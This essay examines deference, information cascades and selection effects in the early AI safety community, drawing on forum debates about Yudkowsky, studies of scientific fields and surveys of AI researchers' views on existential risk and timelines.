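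Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought most effective altruists should give his views more weight. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, he argued that opening up a new subject is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said that people with cleaner records had them mostly because they had never made a big claim, and that we mainly need other thinkers to help us decide which of the many possible ideas to take seriously.

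Ngo also thought that Garfinkel's method rewarded the wrong people. Someone who publishes independent impressions will make more striking errors than someone who first adjusts them towards everyone else's views. If readers then defer to the people with the fewest errors, they will often be relying on people who deferred to others.

Effective altruists had moved far towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade, and Ngo cited this as stronger evidence than any of the six examples. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if many of them were deferring to him.

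Garfinkel answered by separating two questions: whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He did not disagree with Ngo about originality. But by 2022 hardly anyone in the community doubted that AI risk deserved attention, and it mattered a great deal whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

There are even reasons to trust a pioneer's numbers less. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some people are early only because they become convinced before the evidence justifies it. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example was Karnofsky, who had publicly been fairly dismissive of AI risk, later took it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been slow to do so. But pioneers have had more time to think, and Garfinkel would still defer to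 them somewhat more, all else equal.

Shah gave an example in which a funding decision depends on the probability that AI kills everyone. Suppose a funder could help prevent a pandemic that would cause human extinction. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000, so the work is 10,000 times less valuable than it would be without AI risk. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the value falls by less than half. Shah had only heard secondhand that the 99.99% figure was Yudkowsky's, and became less sure of this during the discussion.

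Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's numbers unchanged, and that once people correct for his overconfidence, the exact weight they give him often matters less than it seems. Suppose a research organisation's work is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and Ngo thinks is 10% likely. Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as Ngo. A donor who halves Yudkowsky's figure, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives Ngo's figure the other 70% would get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 0.2, which is only twice Ngo's estimate. Shah found this a strange way to judge projects, because it would hardly ever make one look more than ten times as good as another.

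Ngo and Shah came closer to agreeing when Ngo described his method differently. He said people should treat each thinker's outlook as a whole, work out what it recommends, and look for a compromise between the recommendations. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one thinker's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still moves a fifth of the resources. Ngo would ideally set the weights by how well each thinker's past advice would have worked. Shah saw no sane way to measure that for Yudkowsky's advice, whereas people state many beliefs that others can check.

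Ngo's argument is strongest for the early years, when very few people were writing about the problem and newcomers first had to find out what there was to think about. It doesn't justify simply adopting Yudkowsky's probabilities. Ngo himself assigned a probability of only about 15 or 20% to Yudkowsky's general outlook.

### Founder effects on research

Following someone's lead on what to think about also has drawbacks. Around 2016, Benson-Tilsen worked on decision theory. When people asked why, he said it would help show what kinds of agent are possible, which would eventually help researchers set an AI's values. He believed this, but in *The problem of graceful deference* he wished he had first given the main reason, which was that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. Anyone who heard only the argument about agents would have counted him as another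 person who had reached the same conclusion independently.

He suspects that Yudkowsky's interests similarly led the whole field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into what he calls "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. He thinks many people share the blame, because they deferred in the same direction. They could have been more open to approaches that didn't suit their own talents. They could also have kept deferring but said so. Listeners could then have questioned Yudkowsky's opinion, or checked that he held it, instead of facing an apparent consensus.

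One reader worried about this advice because they thought a group learns more when people defend their positions with the best arguments they can find. Benson-Tilsen suggested that people give both the cause of their belief and the best argument for it.

Deference is only part of the explanation, even in his own account. People who enjoy mathematics also tend to choose mathematical problems. No one knows whether a public campaign before 2016 would have persuaded many people, since its organisers would have had almost nothing to show them.

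Benson-Tilsen also called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the community, found this strange and listed five errors he thought Yudkowsky had made.

- Yudkowsky aimed to win by building the technology, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build it too.
- He thought a small team could win the race even while it carried the extra burden of making its AI safe.
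- He expected progress to be too fast for the difficulty of the problems, including decision theory, which was still far from solved some 16 years later.
- He wrote and spoke with great confidence and did not explicitly push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He still concentrated on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, and neglected many others.

Dai said these had seemed obvious mistakes at the time and that he had argued against them in writing. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people had wrongly inferred he was also good at choosing a strategy. Anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied Yudkowsky's writings, looked for what they left out, and formed their own view.

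Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take up a whole career, so Dai's advice was unrealistic for someone just starting out. He compared Yudkowsky with the other people available rather than with an ideal strategist, and said Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make social victory possible, by creating a community that cared about the problem. Another reader doubted that this had been a net benefit, saying that one of its main effects was to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted that in 2006 or 2010.

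Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Dai took the praise of Yudkowsky as a defence of deferring to him, while Benson-Tilsen meant that deference had done harm even though people had deferred to the best person available. They still disagreed about how much of the deference was avoidable. Dai wondered whether people had missed the errors because of Yudkowsky's reputation or confident style, or because an organisation he had founded was paying them. Benson-Tilsen said being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. He attributed deference partly to an ordinary human wish to go along with one's group.

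Dai's list is one critic's judgement, made long afterwards, though he says he raised these objections early. His complaint that Yudkowsky did not push back against deference is the most doubtful item, since Garfinkel, who was no defender of Yudkowsky, credited him with often doing so.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A leading figure can shape a field without trying to control it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this in the life sciences, which have enough leading scientists to measure what happens when one dies. They examined 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. Because the software ignored citations and co-authorship,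 a subfield could include people who had never worked with the eminent scientist.

For comparison, they chose 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. They matched papers by journal and year of publication, and approximately by number of authors, citations and the star's age. They measured how publication changed after each death, relative to the comparison subfields over the same years.

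The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The additional papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more that ranked in the least cited quarter. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere, and they cited the star's work less.

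The stars had rarely blocked outsiders deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main US funder's grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The increase after a star's death was about 13% in the subfields of the more cited stars and about 4% in those of the less cited. Newcomers also seemed to enter less readily where the remaining researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or often wrote papers together, though these differences were not statistically significant.

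Early AI safety had a famous figure, a shared set of ideas and a small circle of people, so the same reluctance may have existed there. But the study's numbers can't be applied to early AI safety, because the two fields are too different. The life sciences are huge, with more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools and teaching hospitals alone, and newcomers can challenge a leader with an experiment, whereas newcomers to early AI safety could offer only another argument. That might have made a founder's influence stronger, but the study can't show this, and Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results even to other sciences.

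Azoulay and colleagues also did not show that the star scientists had done harm. The newcomers wrote fewer papers on other subjects, so their total output did not rise. Citations measure how influential papers are, not whether they are right. Azoulay and colleagues also suggested that keeping newcomers out might help a field at its beginning, when shared assumptions let people build on each other's work. A defender of the early AI safety community could argue that its common set of essays helped in the same way.

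### Why the warnings were not enough

Yudkowsky saw the danger early, arguing in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (December 2007) that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultish behaviour unless it makes a constant effort to resist. He compared this effort to air conditioning, which keeps a house cool only while it is running. In his view, a good cause doesn't protect a group, because its supporters are still human, and calling the cause "rationality" doesn't protect it either. He pointed to an earlier group that had rallied around reason and objective reality and become "semicultish" anyway. Six days later he published another essay, *Guardians of Ayn Rand*.

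He wanted people to ask how cultish a group was, and where, instead of whether it was a cult. Even science has the problem to some degree. Journals may favour famous authors, for example, and one way to fight this bias is to hide authors' names from reviewers. At the end of the month, in *Cultish Countercultishness*, he warned against anxiously looking for reassurance. People who read that cults deprive their members of sleep may notice that their own group doesn't, and conclude that all is well.

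The warnings about deference reached the people who needed them. One LessWrong reader who had spent two weekends at the institute's house for visiting fellows reported that people there were generally expected to have read most of Yudkowsky's essays. The reader said this might look cultish, but joked that they had at least read the essays about cults, and also found a great deal of disagreement in the house. Muehlhauser, defending the time he had spent on a history of the field's early ideas, said that showing how many people had contributed could "reduce unwarranted hero worship". Another reader was more worried, because a growing number of people seemed to think they had a moral duty to sacrifice their lives to building Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky did not seem alarmed.

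One weakness of the 2007 essay is that it offers no procedure. Yudkowsky said it was not a catalogue of techniques, and a commenter asked half-seriously for a "cultometer". Another commenter hoped that a group publicly committed to rationality would find criticism harder to dismiss, but wondered whether its members would become more honest or just better at rationalising. A third pointed out that such a group can always redefine rationality to exclude its critics' methods. It is also awkward for readers to learn independence from the person they most depend on, because those who accept the warning because Yudkowsky wrote it are still deferring to him.

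Distrust of established experts may have made this deference worse. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several small groups around the LessWrong community, some of which became abusive. People learned from Yudkowsky's essays that society gets important things wrong, found that they couldn't do much better alone, and looked for someone who could. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

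In Brennan's account, Yudkowsky did not seek this role. He kept his distance from efforts to organise the community and surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him. But many readers arrived wanting a trustworthy authority who would improve their thinking and give them a part in saving humanity, and some found other leaders. Brennan belongs to the community and knew several interviewees personally, which made the interviews unusually candid, but the sample was not representative. The groups were also extreme cases, and most had no direct connection with AI research.

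Brennan noticed that members of the healthier groups spent their time learning to program, writing papers for publication or building things, and could see whether they had succeeded. In the groups that went wrong, people talked for hours about psychology and about each other, and their beliefs could drift far from reality before anything corrected them.

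## How much does agreement within a community prove?

A newcomer to early AI safety would soon have noticed that most people in it believed much the same things. This agreement would be good evidence for those beliefs if each person had examined the question separately. It would prove much less if they had copied one another, or if the people who disagreed had lost interest and left. The newcomer couldn't tell from the agreement alone which of these had happened.

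### How a cascade forms

The standard model of copying comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People in a queue decide, one at a time, whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, and can see the choices of everyone ahead but not their signals. Everyone wants only to choose correctly, not to fit in.

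Suppose each signal is right two times in three, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the people names, which makes the steps easier to follow.

Ann chooses first and follows her signal, since it is all she has. Bob can tell from her choice what her signal was. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own signal. Either way, anyone watching can infer Bob's signal from his choice.

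Carol chooses third. If Ann and Bob both adopted, she knows that both had favourable signals. A signal that is right two times in three doubles the odds, so two of them make it 4 to 1 that adopting is correct. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she should still adopt.

Dan knows that Carol would have adopted regardless of her signal, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, which is called an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, their signals would have cancelled out and Carol would have decided as if she were first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one choice is two ahead of the other.

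Any pair of signals has a 4/9 chance of both being right, a 1/9 chance of both being wrong and a 4/9 chance of cancelling out. A right cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so one cascade in five is wrong. Cascades also start quickly, and fewer than 2% of queues are still without one after ten people.

When a thousand people make the same choice, the odds that they are right are still only 4 to 1, though someone watching may feel almost certain. 998 of them had signals that never reached anyone else. If just 101 people had recorded their signals privately and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

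Bikhchandani and colleagues actually have people toss a coin when their evidence is balanced. This makes Bob's choice harder to interpret, and two cascades in seven are then wrong. Their first example of the general problem is a referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper and so leans towards rejecting it. A third referee who hears of two rejections will lean further. A good paper could become unpublishable because of one or two early mistakes.

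The order in which people choose also matters. If the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second person does best to copy them, and so does everyone after that. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed than the rest, because the second person would then use their own information and the others could learn from it.

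Something similar may have happened in early AI safety. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke first and had thought about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone who came later. Each newcomer could sensibly follow them, and the community could grow for years while adding little to its founders' evidence. The comparison has limits, though, because Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it often unrealistic for the first person to decide everything, and expected early people to have a disproportionate influence instead.

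### Do people really behave like this?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the model into a game. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held the reverse. Without knowing which urn was in use, each student privately saw one ball from it and then publicly guessed the urn. A correct guess earned two dollars. In 56 rounds of this version, an early lead for one urn made a cascade possible, and a cascade formed in 41 of them.

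So cascades formed in about three-quarters of the rounds where they could. In the other rounds, someone guessed according to their own ball when the earlier guesses should have outweighed it. This made them more likely to lose their two dollars, but it gave everyone after them fresh evidence. The sequences were short, so the game is limited evidence about how long a cascade would last among hundreds of people.

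Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know what private evidence people had. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a field experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own private evidence. It also cites a study of kidney patients who turned down good organs because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

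Unlike people in a queue, researchers explain themselves. According to the 2021 review, people who can see everyone's signals eventually settle on the right choice, because the evidence keeps accumulating. If they can see only choices, evidence stops accumulating once a cascade starts. Early AI safety was somewhere in between. Its leading figures published long arguments that anyone could check, but a newcomer who saw clever people donate to the institute, or give up careers to work there, saw only their choices.

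In theory, cascades are much less of a problem when people can give any answer in a continuous range, because small differences in their answers reveal small differences in their evidence. AI timelines allow this, since someone can answer 2035 or 2041. But the listener also needs to know how much of the answer the speaker took from other people, and speakers rarely mention it.

### Why new evidence breaks a cascade

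A cascade is fragile because it rests on little evidence. If people follow their own signals when the evidence is balanced, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many people join. If someone then publishes contrary evidence only as strong as one person's private signal, the odds drop to 2 to 1. The next person with an unfavourable signal is at even odds, follows that signal, and rejects what everyone else adopted. People's choices become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that even weaker evidence is enough when people break ties by tossing a coin.

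A little public evidence can therefore help a lot. In one of their calculations, each signal is right three times in four. With no public evidence, the chance of ending up in the right cascade is 81%. With an average of one public signal per thousand decisions, the chance rises to 86%, and with ten it is 98%.

One example is a village in New Mexico with 84 corn growers. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one. Nobody was growing it in 1945, but 60% of the growers were by 1947. By 1949 only 3% were, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

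The villagers could test their consensus by eating the corn, but the early AI safety community had no comparable test for its main theories. Even a weak consensus could therefore last a long time without any result that might overturn it. The community's consensus lasted until 2016, but this is little evidence that it was well founded, because a cascade looks the same as a sound consensus until new evidence arrives.

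### AI timelines and the same ten people

AI timelines are the clearest case in which members of the community suspected themselves of mistaking deference for independent agreement. By 2022 it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those people had worked out their own view. If so, people were treating one another's answers as independent when all of them might trace back to the same small group (Clarke used ten people as an illustration).

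Clarke worried that hearing the same views repeatedly would make people too sure of their dates and lead them to think the question was largely settled. Groups who mostly talked to each other might also converge on a date for no good reason.

Several readers recognised the problem. One had spent a year asking people where their timelines came from and had rarely got an answer. This reader remembered more than a dozen people saying, in about 2018, that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability, because clever people they trusted had said so. When the reader asked some of those clever people, they said they had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI did reach that level about a year later.

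The dozen people in this story were right, but their agreement added almost nothing to what Hassabis had said.

Another reader pointed out that technical arguments do not necessarily solve this. If a person you admire says that AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, you may think the reasons persuaded you when you are really deferring to the person. You also do not know which reasons they left out, or why you ended up talking to them instead of someone who disagrees.

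Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong about whom they deferred to on AI timelines (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Respondents named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own impression.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report estimating when computers would have enough power to train an AI that could transform the world. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, and each was named roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list, or more. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed only slightly.

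They also grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano went into one group, along with Cotra's report, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. Kokotajlo had a group to himself. So the five most popular people, other than the respondents themselves, represented about three separate lines of thought.

This fits Clarke's suspicion fairly well, although Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents named and by how many relied on themselves. Both findings may overstate how independently people in the community think. Some of the people named less often were probably deferring to those named more often. People who had a view of their own may have been more willing to answer, and a reader of the results added that people may not like to admit, even to themselves, that they have none. It is also unclear how much thinking someone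 must do before a view counts as their own.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not have been typical even of forum users. They also answered in 2022, well after the early period. Before 2016 there were fewer people to follow, and Cotra's report did not exist. One commenter on Clarke's essay said that Yudkowsky's case for dangerous AI had made sense to them when they read it in 2014 and 2015, but that they had mostly deferred to him because he seemed so much cleverer than they were.

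### Counting one source ten times

A simple calculation shows how badly this kind of mistake can mislead. Suppose you start at even odds on a claim, and someone with good evidence for it tells you the odds are 3 to 1 in favour. You should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. If a second person has separate evidence that is just as good, you should multiply the odds by 3 again, to get 9 to 1. After ten such people, the odds would be 59,049 to 1.

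But if all ten are relying on the same report, and that report justifies odds of 3 to 1, then the odds should still be 3 to 1 after hearing from all of them. Someone who multiplies the ten sets of odds together will be 99.998% sure of the claim when they should be 75% sure.

Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Suppose each of the ten reads the report and also has a little evidence of their own, worth odds of 1.2 to 1. Each would then report odds of 3.6 to 1. The correct combined odds count the report once and each person's own evidence separately, which gives about 19 to 1. Multiplying the ten reported figures instead gives more than 365,000 to 1.

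No one has shown that anyone in the community did this arithmetic explicitly. But people can make the same mistake without calculating anything, because they tend to become surer of an opinion each time they hear it from another friend. The mistake is hard to avoid even for people who try. To combine ten people's figures of 3.6 to 1 correctly, they would need to know that all ten relied on the same report and how much each person added, and they can't work out either from the figures alone.

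### Who becomes an expert?

Agreement can mislead even if nobody copies anyone. Suppose 1,000 people study a theory and judge it for themselves, and 100 find it convincing. People who believe a theory are much more likely to make a career of it. If 80% of the convinced and 2% of the others enter the field, it will have 80 believers and 18 doubters. About 82% of its experts will then accept a theory that convinced only 10% of the people who studied it.

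The outcome depends surprisingly little on how convincing the theory was, as the same calculation shows for other starting points.

| Share of the 1,000 who were convinced | Believers who enter | Doubters who enter | Share of experts who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 10% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 90% | 720 | 2 | More than 99% |

Almost every expert in a field may agree because nearly everyone who looked at it was convinced, or because only about half were and the rest left. You would have to ask the people who left to find out which, and nobody keeps a list of them.

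*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a LessWrong essay, gives the example of a survey of philosophers in which 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but Lewis discounted their opinion because of this kind of selection, and it isn't clear which group is the better guide.

According to the essay, the problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational and had the same values. People come across different evidence by chance, and those whose evidence favours a theory have more reason to study it further. One reader objected that perfectly rational people with the same starting assumptions would talk until they agreed. The author replied that, to agree, they would have to exchange every belief faster than any of them could form new ones. That is a fair answer for real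 research communities, where people who leave a subject usually stop discussing it.

Long arguments, such as the case for AI risk, make the selection stronger. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each one convinces 70% of the people who reach it. Of 1,000 people, 300 leave after the first step, another 210 leave after the second, and only 168 accept the conclusion.

Whenever those 168 people meet a sceptic, the sceptic objects to a step that most people who considered it found convincing. They have probably heard the objection before and know the standard reply, which the sceptic may not. Nearly everyone they know who has followed the whole argument accepts it, and they can honestly report that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. All of this would be true whether or not the conclusion was correct.

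Selection also affects which arguments get developed. People convinced that AI could kill everyone may spend years looking for better ways to show it, and few sceptics put as much work into the other side. The best case against the idea may never get written, because a neuroscientist or engineer who could write it may not want to spend a career arguing about something they consider silly.

*In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes selection effects as an extremely important factor in the movement's thinking about AI. It says that members didn't seem to appreciate how qualitative the main arguments were, including those for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, or how dangerous that was in combination with selection. A qualitative argument depends much more than a proof on the judgement of the people who assess it, so it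 matters more who they are.

Outside review does not entirely remove the problem. A commenter on *Concerns over EA's possible neglect of experts* noted that Open Philanthropy often paid specialists to review its reports, and guessed that it chose people interested enough in the movement's ideas to engage with them carefully. If so, the reviewers, like the community's members, were selected partly for their interest in those ideas. But the commenter saw little use in paying someone likely to misrepresent the report, and thought this ruled out a good many specialists.

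### Good arguments produce agreement too

None of this shows that the community was wrong. The evidence for evolution also convinces most people who study it, and biologists who accept evolution are more likely to become evolutionary biologists. This kind of self-selection is a reason to give the experts' agreement less weight and to examine their arguments more closely.

People at MIRI thought that critics overstated the problem. They pointed out that the institute began among technology enthusiasts, with the aim of building advanced AI as quickly as possible, so its staff had no obvious motive for deciding that AI was dangerous. They also said that Peter Thiel, their first big donor, lost interest within a few years because he found them too gloomy. Machine learning researchers, who vastly outnumber people working on AI risk, have good reasons of their own to argue that their work is safe.

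Yudkowsky changed his mind against his interests, which is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that people at MIRI believed in the danger because it paid them to. It is a weaker reply to the argument about selection, which does not require anyone to have had a bad motive, because the people who joined him later had mostly read his essays and found them convincing.

MIRI's defenders also argued that selection matters less as a debate gets older. If one side has produced ten arguments and the other only one, the nine missing arguments could change the outcome. After decades of debate, a reader can usually find the main points on both sides with some extra effort. This argument was much more plausible in 2023, when they made it, than it would have been in 2008, when few people outside the community had written anything careful about superintelligence.

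Besides Karnofsky, the outsiders who later came to agree include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, who both began to warn publicly about the danger in 2023. In the cascade model, well-informed people who decide late are the most likely to break a cascade, because they have good reason to trust their own signals. When such people agree with the crowd, their agreement is stronger evidence than another novice's.

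But citing famous converts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio is also selective. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, remained unconvinced. A fairer test would be to choose people without regard to their opinions, have them hear the whole argument, and see how many it persuades.

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to doing this in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and rewarded them for persuading each other. After months of discussion, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a later project, some of the more sceptical forecasters spent many more hours debating with people who were worried about AI, and hardly changed their views.

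These results are evidence against the idea that anyone who engages properly with the arguments will be convinced, but they don't show that the sceptics were right. The later project's organisers chose its forecasters partly because they were sceptical, and the worried participants did not change their minds much either. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mostly on short-term questions.

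### What do AI researchers think?

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems, because the organisers can choose people who have published AI research, whether or not they worry about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5% or 10%.

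Many people who build AI systems therefore thought that the danger was real. Their opinion is better evidence than the same opinion from LessWrong's readers, since most of these researchers had not chosen their field because of the danger. It also undermines both extreme positions, because the median researcher was much more worried than someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd and much less worried than Yudkowsky.

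The survey has weaknesses of its own. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their answers were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Clarke was glad that few respondents to the survey about deference relied on polls like this, partly because of this inconsistency and partly because forecasting is not an AI researcher's job.

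The surveyed researchers were also not entirely independent of the community. By 2023, newspapers had been covering the arguments in Bostrom's book for years. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had read, in which case treating their answers as separate evidence partly counts the same source twice. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, also grew out of the community.

Readers of AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* disagreed about how much expert opinion should count. One objected that a few years earlier people could have cited a near-consensus of experts that AI was not an existential risk, so a consensus that it is one could not be much more reliable. Another answered that the experts' agreement was important evidence because they did not belong to the community. Both have a point. The experts' new opinion is better than the old one if they changed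 their minds because they saw what new systems could do, but not if they were following a change in fashion.

In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind. Perhaps people become worried when they learn the arguments, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

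### The forecasts of November 2026

The question of independence came up again in November 2026, when two groups of forecasters moved their dates earlier, close together in time. The AI Futures Project reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the update's authors now thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timelines had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

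The AI Futures Project's and Sentinel's findings are not independent in the way that two private signals are. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Its members work together and share that estimate, so their agreement adds little to it. Sentinel is a separate group, but anyone who forecasts AI has to rely on the same few companies for much of the important data, and the two groups can read each other's work. Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, was one of the people forum users most often deferred to in 2022, so many people may have moved their dates because his group moved theirs.

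Sharing data is different from copying, however. If two doctors look at the same X-ray and both see a fracture, their agreement protects against a careless reading but not against a faulty image. Similarly, if the estimate of how much AI speeds up research is too high, everyone who relied on it will be wrong.

Forecasters in 2026 at least had something to measure, unlike the early community. People will also know by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project's date was right.

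## How closed was the community, and what did that cost?

The early AI safety community seldom heard from outsiders for much of its history, which made copying and self-selection harder to correct. Its members read the same forum and relied on the same few donors, and most had little contact with university AI researchers. Most of the evidence about this comes from the 2020s, so it describes the early community only indirectly.

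### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outsiders. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would hear about everything new in opera and ballet but might not notice their country sliding into fascism, because their friends all know about the same things.

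Members of an echo chamber hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Under Nguyen's definition, people must also share certain core beliefs to count as members, and those beliefs must include reasons to distrust outsiders. His main example is the followers of Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who constantly attacked the mainstream media and explained away any view that contradicted his own.

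A bubble is fairly easy to correct by showing its members the evidence they have been missing, since they have no particular reason to reject it. Showing outside evidence to people in an echo chamber may only strengthen their beliefs, because they expected outsiders to disagree. A community can be partly a bubble and partly an echo chamber.

In a footnote, Nguyen mentions "cognitive islands", subjects in which nobody can check by observation whether a supposed expert is one. Ethics and aesthetics may be examples. On such an island, well-meaning people can build an echo chamber without someone like Limbaugh manipulating them. Nguyen was not writing about AI, but before 2016 the theory of superintelligence closely resembled a cognitive island. People who couldn't test the experts might well choose the ones who seemed sensible, which often means those who share their views.

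### Why researchers stayed out of academic journals

The community's best defence for being closed is that academics did not want to talk to it, so its members had to talk mainly to each other. The AI professor David Krueger told Celia Ford, for her Transformer article on insularity, that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work internally, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

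Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in the rest of the world. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to write their reviews. On LessWrong, an author may get detailed comments within hours. A former neuroscientist commenting on Krueger's LessWrong post *Publish or perish* thought other sciences should copy the forum, because experts discuss journal articles privately but blog posts publicly.

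The argument about speed is much stronger for 2025 than for 2005. Nobody writing about superintelligence in 2005 had to keep up with a new AI model every few months, and a year's delay would have done little harm to a theory about machines that did not exist. Academic publishers also accepted some work on the subject, including papers by Bostrom and a book chapter by Yudkowsky.

*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) gave a less flattering account of why researchers outside universities did not publish. Krueger had urged several of them to submit their work to machine learning conferences, and he retold these conversations as a single "stylized" exchange. They first said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested that they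 learn or hire someone, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that their funders should require work that outsiders could read and assess. He added, "cynically", that staying out of journals protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in their subject has to come and talk to them.

Other readers found this last suggestion far-fetched. The work was free to read on a public forum, and one reader thought it much more likely that people found academic writing boring and so exaggerated the burden. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of their behaviour and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

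A more substantial objection came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper. This researcher estimated that getting results into a conference would at least halve some people's real progress. They also said they talked regularly with neuroscientists, and that many more neuroscientists knew their ideas than if they had spent the same time on journal papers. Sometimes, after reading a neuroscience paper closely, they spoke to its author and learned that they might be the first person to have read it that closely, apart from the author's collaborators and referees.

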